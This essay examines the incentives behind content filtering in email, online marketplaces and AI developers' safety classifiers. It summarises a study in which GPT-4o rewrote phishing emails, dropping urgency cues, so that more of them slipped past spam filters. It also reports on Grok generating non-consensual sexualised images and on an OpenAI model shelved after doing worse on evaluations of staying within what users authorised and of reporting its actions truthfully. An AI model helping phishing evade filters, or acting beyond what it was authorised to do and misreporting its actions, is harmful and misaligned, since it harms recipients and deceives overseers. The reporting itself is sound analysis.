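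John Levine, an email expert, thought the fears were overblown. In *How Bad is Goodmail?* (2006), he agreed that the payments created "unfortunate incentives" but noted that users could easily switch email providers. He also argued a single call from a customer whose granddaughter's pictures hadn't arrived would wipe out the revenue from thousands of messages. At $2.50 per 1,000 messages, a support call that cost AOL $5 would indeed use up the entire fee for 2,000 messages, even before Goodmail took its share.

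During the dispute, AOL blocked messages that linked to the protest site DearAOL.com. EFF reported that more than 100 people who had signed the petition wrote to friends at AOL and had their messages returned. AOL soon fixed the problem. EFF's point, which held whether or not the blocking was deliberate, was that a small organisation without publicity might wait much longer for a correction, or decide to pay.

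A year after the announcement, *Goodmail, One Year Later* (Seltzer, 2007) found no sign of the predicted harm. About 300 brands had signed up, and AOL insisted its share of the revenue was tiny. EFF's Danny O'Brien replied that it was too early to judge and that AOL would be more tempted as its subscription income fell. AOL and Yahoo promised EFF they would keep their unpaid lists of trusted senders.

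Yahoo ended its deal with Goodmail in February 2010 because it believed it could provide the same service itself, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Goodmail closed a year later. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) recalled that some mailing services had offered Goodmail to their customers free and still struggled to get them to use it. Most companies that sent mail people wanted were reaching the inbox without it.

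The weak demand for Goodmail's certification suggests that AOL and Yahoo didn't make their filters much worse for senders who didn't pay, since that should have led more senders to buy it. But Goodmail's high set-up costs and limited reach also put customers off. The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen if the payments were large or if users couldn't leave.

Return Path continued to offer senders paid certification for Yahoo, Hotmail and Comcast, but it did not guarantee that their mail would reach the inbox, and it removed senders that fell below its standards.

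### Mailing services

Services such as AWeber send newsletters and offers for businesses. They usually charge these businesses by the number of messages or contacts, so they earn more when customers send more. Many now also offer AI writing tools. If nobody filtered the mail on the receiving end, these services would have little reason to turn away a paying customer with a dubious mailing list.

Gmail's and Outlook's filters give email-sending services a financial reason to stop their customers from sending spam. Suppose a service sends a million messages a day from one shared domain, and 800 recipients complain, a rate of 0.08%. A new customer then emails a bought list of 50,000 people, and 2% of them complain. That adds 1,000 complaints and raises the overall rate to 0.17%, above the level Google recommends. If Gmail starts sending every customer's newsletters to the spam folder, the service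 could lose far more than the new customer pays.

A mailing service can reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate domain, but then it has less reason to care what any one customer sends. How strict it is depends partly on how well the companies receiving the mail can trace spam back to it.

### How much spam does AI write?

In the best-known estimate, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that AI had written about 51% of the spam in their sample by April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. The researchers used three AI detectors and checked them against emails sent before ChatGPT's release.

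Barracuda had already caught every message in the sample, so the study can't show whether AI helps spam get through. Suppose AI writes 51% of all spam, and a filter misses 0.2% of the AI-written messages but only 0.1% of the others. AI's share of the caught spam would still be 51%, but two thirds of the spam that reached inboxes would be AI-written.

Researchers found that spammers used AI to polish their writing and produce several versions of the same message. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, wasn't worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained plain text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

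Testing whether AI rewriting beats a filter requires sending the same message in both forms. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite the subject and text of 600 old phishing emails. They told it to avoid urgency, deadlines and sums of money, and to greet the recipient properly. For a second version, they also showed it three examples of successful rewriting. They sent the emails to Gmail accounts, recorded which reached the inbox, and ran similar tests on two other filters.

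| Filter | Originals missed (of 600) | AI rewrites missed | AI rewrites with examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |

Gmail's miss rate rose from about 2% to nearly 20%. In a second set of 400 longer emails, most of which offered large sums of money, Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 after simple rewriting, and 51 after rewriting with examples.

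Real spammers would probably get worse results than this test did. It changed only the words of the emails and kept the sender details, but it presumably couldn't reproduce the bad record of the servers that sent the originals. Gmail also wrongly flagged 27 of 600 legitimate emails (4.5%), which is more than most people would tolerate and suggests that the test differed from ordinary use. But a fraudster writing from a hacked account with a good record might do as well as the test did.

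Afane and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on AI-rewritten phishing emails, which raised the classifiers' average accuracy on such emails by 10 to 13 percentage points. The advantage of rewriting may therefore not last if filters are trained on rewritten emails.

### Does a provider favour mail from its own tool?

No published test seems to have compared how Gmail or Outlook treats messages written with its own assistant and with another company's. Afane and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the rewriting, so their Gmail results don't show how Gmail treats messages written with Google's assistant.

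A small clue comes from a test of whether AI models could act as filters themselves. Of 400 phishing emails that GPT-4o had rewritten using examples, OpenAI's own model missed 47, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet missed 46 and Google's Gemini 1.5 missed 124. OpenAI's model was neither unusually lenient nor unusually good at catching its own work, so sharing a model between the writing tool and the filter didn't create a bias in this test. A company could still add a rule that favours its customers.

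An email provider would also gain little by filtering messages written with its own assistant more leniently. Google offers Help Me Write for free, and large-scale spammers can use any model and send from their own servers. A provider that did want to favour its own customers could identify their messages from its record of which drafts its assistant wrote.

Outsiders could test for this by having Help Me Write draft a set of borderline sales emails. They would send each one twice, from similar accounts, once directly from the draft and once after pasting the text into a new message. The wording, links and senders' records would match, so a consistent difference in delivery would suggest that Gmail was using its own record of where the text came from. If 20% of the pasted emails went to spam, the testers would need about 1,100 emails of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point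 difference. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) provides 23,100 labelled variants of real emails, with link and attachment details, which could serve as raw material.

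## What happens when marketplaces give sellers AI tools and police their listings?

Marketplaces take a commission on sales, so they have a reason to help sellers publish more listings. An email provider, by contrast, earns nothing by delivering a stranger's message. Amazon and eBay both offer sellers AI that writes listings, and both also decide which listings buyers see.

AI text is easy to produce, and it can harm a marketplace in three ways. It can contain false claims about a product. It can make everyone's writing look good, so that a well-written listing or job application is no longer evidence of a careful seller or an able worker. And it can leave buyers and employers with more listings and applications than they can read.

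### What the tools write

On Amazon, a seller can type a few words, upload up to three photographs, link to a product page on another site or submit a spreadsheet. Amazon's AI then drafts the title, bullet points and description. It also tries to fill in details the seller left out, such as the colour, the style or whether the product needs batteries. Amazon says the tools now generate more than 70% of the product attributes it requires. Another tool, Enhance My Listing, continuously suggests changes to live listings, according to Amazon's *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2026).

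Amazon says independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025. About 1.3 million sellers had used its listing tools by September of that year, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). One of them, a maker of trailer hitches, told Amazon that a listing used to take 30 to 45 minutes and now takes less than five. At that rate, listing 1,000 products would take about 80 hours instead of about 600, whether the seller is an honest manufacturer or sells junk.

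eBay's "Magical Listing Tool" starts from photographs and produces a title, description, category and suggested price, as eBay's *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution* explains. Other eBay tools replace the background of a picture or draft answers to buyers' questions. eBay's *Our Impact* puts the number of sellers who have used its AI features at more than 10 million, and the number of listings made with their help at more than 300 million, or about 30 per seller.

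These totals show only how many people tried the tools. Value Added Resource's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* points out that they leave out whether the listings were accurate, whether sellers kept using the features and whether they sold more. When Liz Morton, who writes for that site, photographed a mousepad with a sea turtle on it, eBay's newest listing tool identified it first as a ceramic plaque and then as a refrigerator magnet, and repeated the mistakes in the title, category and product details, according to Shopifreaks' *eBay promotes its AI listing tools as leveling the field* (2026). One example can't establish an error rate, but it shows how a single misidentification can spread through a whole listing. eBay offered that version only to new, returning and casual sellers, who may be the least likely to check every field.

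Amazon makes its sellers responsible for such mistakes. Sellers who use the AI's text agree that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate and legal, but they may not review it carefully. Amazon's Seller Assistant is a chatbot that also gives advice on stock, prices and listings. Its hundreds of thousands of active users accept its recommendations more than 90% of the time, according to Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*. They may accept so many because the advice is good, but if sellers approve AI-written product details as readily, their review will catch few errors.

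Amazon also says listings made with its tools score 40% higher on overall quality. It measures the quality of AI-assisted listings with automated data scores, manual audits, seller feedback and "listing acceptance rates". Amazon doesn't explain whether this last measure means acceptance by sellers or by its own filter. If it means the filter, Amazon judges its writing tool partly by how often the output passes. That would encourage the tool's developers to follow Amazon's rules, but it would also reward them for wording that the filter should have flagged but didn't.

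### What the screening counts leave out

Amazon's automated systems scan billions of attempted changes to product pages every day, according to Amazon's summary of its work in 2025. They also check reviews before publication, and that year they blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews. Amazon reported that in 2024 it blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them.

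Like the ad platforms' percentages, that 99% leaves out listings nobody suspected. The count of blocked reviews covers "suspected" fakes, so it also includes some real reviews. If Amazon blocked 300 million reviews and was wrong about 1% of them, it blocked 3 million real ones. Amazon doesn't publish that error rate or the share of blocked reviews that AI wrote.

eBay says it removes 98% of prohibited items before they go live and took down 5.9 million items in a year. The two numbers fit together in more than one way. If the 5.9 million were the 2% that eBay removed after publication, it must have stopped about 289 million earlier. If they were all the prohibited items it found, only about 118,000 ever went live. A reader can't tell which is closer to the truth.

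European law makes Amazon disclose more. Amazon's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to transparency reports and to yearly audits by the accounting firm KPMG. The data Amazon lists for approved researchers include the share of outside complaints about illegal content that it accepts as valid. That share doesn't account for bad listings that nobody complained about, such as a supplement with an invented ingredient that buyers never test.

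Amazon's filter also has to check changes proposed by Amazon's own tool, Enhance My Listing, because both work on the same product pages. Amazon could record which changes came from the tool and publish how often buyers later returned those products as "not as described", compared with products whose pages sellers wrote themselves. Its headline figures don't include this comparison.

### What a marketplace earns from a bad listing

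Amazon provides Seller Assistant at no additional cost. Sellers on its professional plan pay $39.99 a month plus selling fees, so the AI earns Amazon money mainly by bringing in more sellers and more sales. In the cut-off formula, this revenue is part of *r*, which is the same for a listing written by hand. A free tool therefore gives a marketplace a reason to want more listings, but little reason to favour listings from its own tool over equally popular ones written with ChatGPT.

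eBay credits AI with additional sales too. Its chief executive, Jamie Iannone, said that AI-improved titles in product ads shown through Google had led to better rankings and more sales, according to Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025). He gave no figure for the increase. Better titles can raise sales by helping people find what they want or by promising more than the product delivers, and only the second kind of sale tends to come back as a return.

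Suppose a marketplace earns $3 on each sale. If the buyer returns the item, the marketplace loses that $3 and spends $8 on shipping and customer service. A listing makes money for the marketplace as long as buyers return fewer than 27% of the items, so a somewhat misleading listing with a 20% return rate earns an average of 80 cents per order. If each buyer who returns an item also spends less in future, costing the marketplace another $5, the limit drops to 19% and the same listing loses money. If the seller pays the $8 but the marketplace still loses the $5, the limit rises to 38%.

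A marketplace has a reason to prevent returns only to the extent that it pays for them or loses buyers over them. It still has more to lose from a bad listing than Meta does from a scam ad, because buyers know where they made the purchase and can ask for their money back. Hua and Spier's model also predicts that marketplaces will check sellers more carefully, since distrustful buyers offer less for everything.

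A marketplace can profit when sellers crowd it with similar listings. If 500 sellers offer nearly identical phone cases, each has to work harder to appear on the first page of results, and one way to get there is to buy an ad. The crowding also doesn't lead buyers to return a decent case once they find one.

### Fake reviews and the Rytr case

Marketplaces have an interest in removing fake reviews, which mislead their buyers. A company that only sells a review-writing tool doesn't share that interest.

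The AI writing service Rytr had a feature for generating "Testimonial & Review" text. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. In its later order, the FTC said its complaint had described users who generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, and that the FTC saw fake reviews as the feature's "likely only use". Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

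The FTC argued that Rytr gave other people the means to deceive consumers, and that offering a tool which could produce huge numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was an unfair practice. The volumes make the first argument easy to understand. Someone who generates 10,000 reviews in a month produces one about every four minutes, day and night, and can't have tried all those products.

A year later, the FTC cancelled its own order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December. The government's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders that held back AI, but the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also argued that Rytr had never broken the law. The FTC recognised three situations in which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive, and found that Rytr fitted none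 of them:

- The supplier itself writes the deceptive marketing. The complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have done so.
- The product is deceptive by nature. Rytr's tool could also give a real customer a first draft to edit.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint never alleged that Rytr knew this, or even that anybody had published the reviews.

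On unfairness, the FTC found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers and had not properly weighed any injury against the tool's benefits. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in his 2024 dissent that the theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness in the original case. Without that evidence, a heavy user might have been a fraudster or a marketing agency that generated thousands of drafts and threw most of them away. The pencil comparison is less convincing, because a pencil maker can't see what its customers write, while Rytr's records showed which accounts produced reviews in bulk. A limit on reviews per account would have dealt with those users without taking the tool away from people who wanted help with a single review.

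No court ruled on either version. Ferguson had opposed the order from the start and led the two-member commission that reversed it, so the reversal reflects a change of commissioners as well as a legal argument. The FTC says it will still pursue people who use AI to deceive. But a company that sells review-writing software now has little reason to expect FTC action merely because some customers use it heavily, which leaves most of the filtering to the marketplaces.

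### When Freelancer.com gave applicants a writing tool

The most detailed evidence of what happens after a platform gives users an AI writing tool comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small online jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the platform launched a tool that writes a letter for a particular job with one click.

Freelancer.com offered its AI tool for writing application letters only to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). Those plans also let members apply for 100 jobs a month, compared with 50 on a cheaper plan and six on a free one. Freelancer.com thus sold automatic letters and more chances to send them in one package. It logged every click on the tool, so it knew which letters had started as AI drafts, but it didn't tell employers.

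Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the platform's records to study 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. They also measured how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

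Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a letter got higher scores for it, and those who put in more effort were more likely to do the job well if hired. Employers presumably didn't care about the letter for its own sake, but they seem to have understood this connection. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the letter improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26.

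| | Before ChatGPT's release | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Chance that an application wins the job (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better letter | $26 | $15 (from late March 2024) |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |

The fall from $26 to $15 understates the change, because scores also became more spread out. Each additional point was worth about $9.20 to a worker before ChatGPT and about $3.30 after. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that workers spent the least time on tended to score highest.

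General-purpose chatbots arrived in the same period, so Galdin and Silbert's comparison can't show how much of this the platform's own tool caused. Cui and colleagues studied the tool's launch more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. They compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after it launched, and measured how many distinctive words each cover letter shared with the job post.

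Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. Access may also have made employers about 5% more likely to contact a worker, but that estimate was fragile. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It also weakened for letters written without the tool. Workers who still spent ten minutes on a careful letter got less credit for it because employers couldn't tell it from one the tool had generated.

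Employers turned to workers' track records instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Editing still seemed to help. Most workers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but when a worker spent longer than usual revising one, the chance of an offer rose by about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, so the editing itself might not explain the whole increase.

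### If letters told employers nothing

Galdin and Silbert also built a model to estimate who gains and loses if letters become completely uninformative. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a good letter, so they put in more effort, and employers can partly recognise them by their letters. Able workers also tend to charge more. If AI lets everyone write a good letter without effort, employers can judge applicants only by price and visible record. Visible characteristics such as reputation explained just 3% of the estimated differences in ability, so employers choose on price more often, and cheaper, less able workers win more of the jobs.

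In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages made up for weaker work. A platform has little reason to use enforcement to fix a loss that its paying customers barely notice.

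These estimates describe an extreme case. Letters still had some value to employers in 2024, and the model deliberately ignores everything else AI might change, such as how well people code. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the months after the tool's launch. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the number of hires falls by only 1.5%. Most of the simulated damage comes from changes in who gets the work, which don't show up in totals.

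The same reasoning should apply to product listings, though less strongly. A clear, complete description used to suggest that the seller had made an effort. If Amazon's tool improves everyone's listings, buyers get better information about each product but lose a clue about the seller. They can still rely on reviews, returns and brand names, whereas an employer choosing among first-time freelancers may have only their cover letters.

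### Would screening for AI origin help?

It would do little about false claims, because a dishonest seller can write them by hand and an AI tool can produce them by accident, as eBay's did when it misdescribed a mousepad. To catch either kind, a marketplace has to compare the listing with the product. Amazon already does something similar for safety labels. Its Omniscan system checks whether essential details are readable and in the right language, and has produced sets of images for more than 12 million products. A similar check could compare a warehouse photograph with the colour, size and materials that the AI filled in.

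Checking whether AI wrote a review is also a poor way to tell if the review is honest, because a real customer may use a chatbot and a paid reviewer may write without one. It is more useful to check whether the reviewer bought the product and whether the account praises many unrelated brands in a single day.

Screening for AI-written text is most useful where readers used the writing to judge the writer's effort. If employers on Freelancer.com knew which cover letters came from the tool, an unassisted letter might regain some of its value. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of AI-assisted cover letters, supports this. Once recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

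Freelancer.com wouldn't need a detector, since it could use its own click records to label letters written with its AI tool. But the label would penalise the customers who pay for the tool, and they could avoid it by pasting the job post into ChatGPT instead. It would also count against a skilled programmer with weak English, whose letter was never a good guide to the quality of their code. An employer would learn more from a short paid test task, which an applicant could fake only if AI could do the actual work.

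Removing applications written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool would only partly reduce crowding. After ChatGPT's release, workers used the tool for 14% of applications, or about nine of the 63 that an average job attracted. Removing those nine would leave 54, still nearly twice as many as before the release. Some of the rest were surely written with other AI tools, which Freelancer.com's logs don't record, but a larger share of applications also came from people who had never won a job on the platform. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers receive around 60 applications "within a few minutes". Those employers need fewer or better-sorted applications, whether or not AI wrote them.

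Marketplaces can reduce crowding directly by limiting how much each seller uploads. In September 2023, when people were uploading AI-written books to Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon limited each publisher to three new titles a day. It also required publishers to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about AI help with editing, and it didn't pass that information on to readers. Three titles a day is still more than 1,000 a year, so the limit stops only the most extreme publishers and hardly affects anyone who writes their own books. A lower limit would reduce crowding further without requiring Amazon to detect AI, but it would also block some legitimate publishers with large catalogues.

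Freelancer.com has always had this kind of limit on how many jobs a member may apply for each month. It charges members for a higher limit, and the plan that allows 100 applications is the one that includes the AI tool.

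## Do the same pressures act on AI developers' safety classifiers?

Marketplaces and email providers filter content after somebody has submitted it, but an AI developer can filter while its model is still writing. Like an ad platform, the developer earns money from use and risks losing revenue whenever it refuses a customer. But the possible harm can be much worse than a bad product listing that leads to a return. Anthropic built some of its classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons.

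### Where a classifier sits

An input safety classifier examines the user's request. An output classifier examines the reply, often while the model is producing it, and can cut it off partway. Some classifiers look at both together, because whether a list of chemicals is dangerous can depend on the conversation. Developers also train the main model to refuse some requests, so the classifiers are a second safeguard.

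Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds these classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to separate content it wants to block from content it wants to allow. It then trains smaller models on examples it creates from those rules. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of refusing outright. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

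The biology classifier is supposed to flag harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. It also flags some requests that are very likely harmless but close to those categories. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and widening it has the same effect as lowering a threshold.

The cut-off formula shows why the margin might be very wide. Suppose a developer loses $1 in revenue and goodwill when it blocks a harmless request, and $1 million on average when it helps a malicious user. (Most such users would fail, but a few could do enormous damage.) The developer should then block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being malicious, compared with a cut-off of 36% in the advertising example.

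No classifier can measure a probability that small, so in practice the developer has to decide which whole subjects to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives, but said that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Malicious requests are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. If 100 of 10 million biology requests are malicious, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate will block about 100,000 harmless ones.

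### What strictness costs

Classifiers use computing power and can slow down replies. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers" added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it described a newer version that added about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, mainly because a check that used little computing screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a check that used more. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The computing required therefore depends heavily on the design, and strict filtering doesn't always need much.

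An average refusal rate can hide serious problems for some customers. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Most people would never notice that, but a virologist might have nearly every question blocked. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later gave the same figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the classifier still blocks dual-use requests, both descriptions can be right only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from harmless requests. That is plausible, because the earlier classifier blocked almost all biology requests.

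The 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate. It also describes two changes at once, a boundary that blocks less and a classifier that distinguishes better, and only the second improves detection.

The same goes for cybersecurity. Anthropic expects users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The company may have good reasons for the rule, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, but this part of the drop doesn't show that the filter has become more accurate.

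Anthropic says Fable 5.1 addresses feedback about safeguards, price and data retention, so customers had evidently complained about the safeguards. Strict safeguards can also lower a model's published scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened.

A developer can reduce these losses without loosening the filter for everyone by giving flagged customers a fallback answer instead of a refusal. A wrong flag then does less damage, because the customer still receives an answer. If that lowers *c* in the advertising example from 4 to 1, the cut-off falls from 36% to 18%, and the company can be much stricter.

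Anthropic also offers vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic says it vets customers on who they are and what work they do, not how much they spend. That would distinguish the arrangement from Meta's tolerance of its largest advertisers, though there may be some resemblance. The comparison would become more worrying if large customers began passing the vetting more easily.

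### A safeguard users couldn't see

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which acted on requests about developing frontier language models without telling users. Users objected. In a statement that Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It had thought that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and make very few mistakes.

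Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Claude Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

As with silent demotion in search, customers who can't see a filter have no reason to leave over it, which weakens one of the main restraints on a company's mistakes. Unlike the others, this filter affected people who develop frontier models and may become Anthropic's competitors, so strictness could help Anthropic's business as well as cost it sales. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid accelerating those most willing to break its terms, and its statements show no commercial motive. But outsiders would have had difficulty checking a filter they couldn't see.

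### What carries over from search, mail and markets

Like platforms, AI developers choose their own thresholds, hold most of the data on errors and lose revenue when their filters are stricter. Only Anthropic knows what share of the requests it blocks are malicious, just as only Meta knows how many honest advertisers it bans.

AI developers get more one-sided feedback than email providers, though. Gmail's users report spam that the filter missed and rescue good messages from the spam folder, so Google learns about both kinds of error. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person. A nurse may complain if the classifier wrongly blocks her question, but somebody who gets help making a weapon won't report the mistake. A developer that adjusted its filter only in response to complaints would therefore keep loosening it.

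Developers try to make up for the lack of complaints about missed harmful content by paying people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic had two outside organisations test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, in addition to automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards). Such tests are the main substitute for complaints, but they find only the failures that testers think to look for.

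Because catastrophes are rare, a company also has little experience to learn from. A marketplace can count returns and adjust its filter within weeks, but years may pass before a capable attacker tests a biology classifier. The company can't tell from a year without incidents whether the classifier worked or no capable attacker tried to get past it.

Legal and reputational losses should make developers stricter than platforms, since they can't so easily blame a user for words their own model wrote. The judge in *Bouck v. Meta* reasoned similarly about AI-generated ad copy. But no company can lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to a disaster that cost $5 trillion, it would bear at most a tenth of the harm. This limit hardly matters for a single request, because a tenth of such a disaster is still reason enough to block. It matters more when the company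 decides how much to spend on better safeguards or how long to delay a launch, because it is weighing a cost it will definitely bear against a small chance of a loss that would fall mostly on others.

### Grok and X

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI owned both Grok, a chatbot that can generate images, and X (formerly Twitter), the social network where those images spread. It had bought X in March 2025. X users could ask Grok to edit someone's photograph, free within daily limits, and the result appeared on the network.

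Around the end of 2025, many users began asking Grok for pictures of real women and children undressed or in revealing clothes. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse images, reported criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Newswav reported that users had shared them on a dark web forum and boasted about how easy they were to make.

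When Grok posted images on X, the company knew where they came from without using a detector. This gave X the full advantage that an integrated company can have over an outsider in tracing images. X also controlled the generator, so it could have prevented the images from being made. Grok's failure was therefore mostly one of policy and enforcement, and better knowledge of the images' origin would have helped very little.

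The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, X first responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This warning put the responsibility on users and did not change the generator.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing on its network to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still let people create images for free. X apparently expected subscribers to be afraid to make anything illegal because their names and payment details were on file. TechSpot noted that the standalone app doesn't share its images publicly, and suggested that X mainly wanted to get the controversial edits out of the public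 feed.

Requiring payment probably reduced the number of images greatly, since most users of X don't subscribe, but it didn't change what subscribers could ask for. It also turned a free feature into a reason to subscribe, so generation revenue (*g*) now depended on the service causing the harm. Critics in Nolan's article called the step "insulting" and "not effective". We can't tell whether xAI wanted the money or just the quickest available way to limit image generation.

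Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, when the paywall had been its main response for less than a week, X announced stronger measures. It said that no user, paying or not, could now edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. It also blocked users from creating such images in places where they are illegal, including the UK.

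Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. It was right to, because TechSpot reported that The Verge had found people in the UK could still use the service to undress images of real women. Reuters also found that Grok generated sexualised images of people even when users said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

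### What the regulator could reach

British law treats AI-made images shared on a social network like any other post. But according to the law firm Katten, it doesn't cover some chatbots that interact with only one user at a time. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Moving image generation from X to the app limited what Ofcom could investigate, whether or not xAI intended that.

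Unlike journalists, Ofcom can require X to provide information and fine the company for inaccurate or late answers. In February and March it also planned to test X and Grok from its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

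Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows how slowly regulators can act. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and hadn't yet issued even provisional findings. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, a gap not directly related to the Grok reports. After X closed the gap, Ofcom dropped that part of the case without ruling on it.

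X changed Grok's rules within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any fine was possible. Several governments were looking into the matter, and the UK was considering a ban on X. This suggests that publicity and the prospect of serious penalties influenced X more than the formal procedure did. Companies may therefore respond more slowly to harms that attract no headlines.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

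OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra points the other way. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the launch, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

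Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its actions truthfully.

OpenAI was judging a whole model here, not using a classifier to judge individual replies. But it was in the same position as a company with a filter, because it had set the standard, had run the tests and stood to lose sales from a strict result. It still concluded that its own product did not meet the standard.

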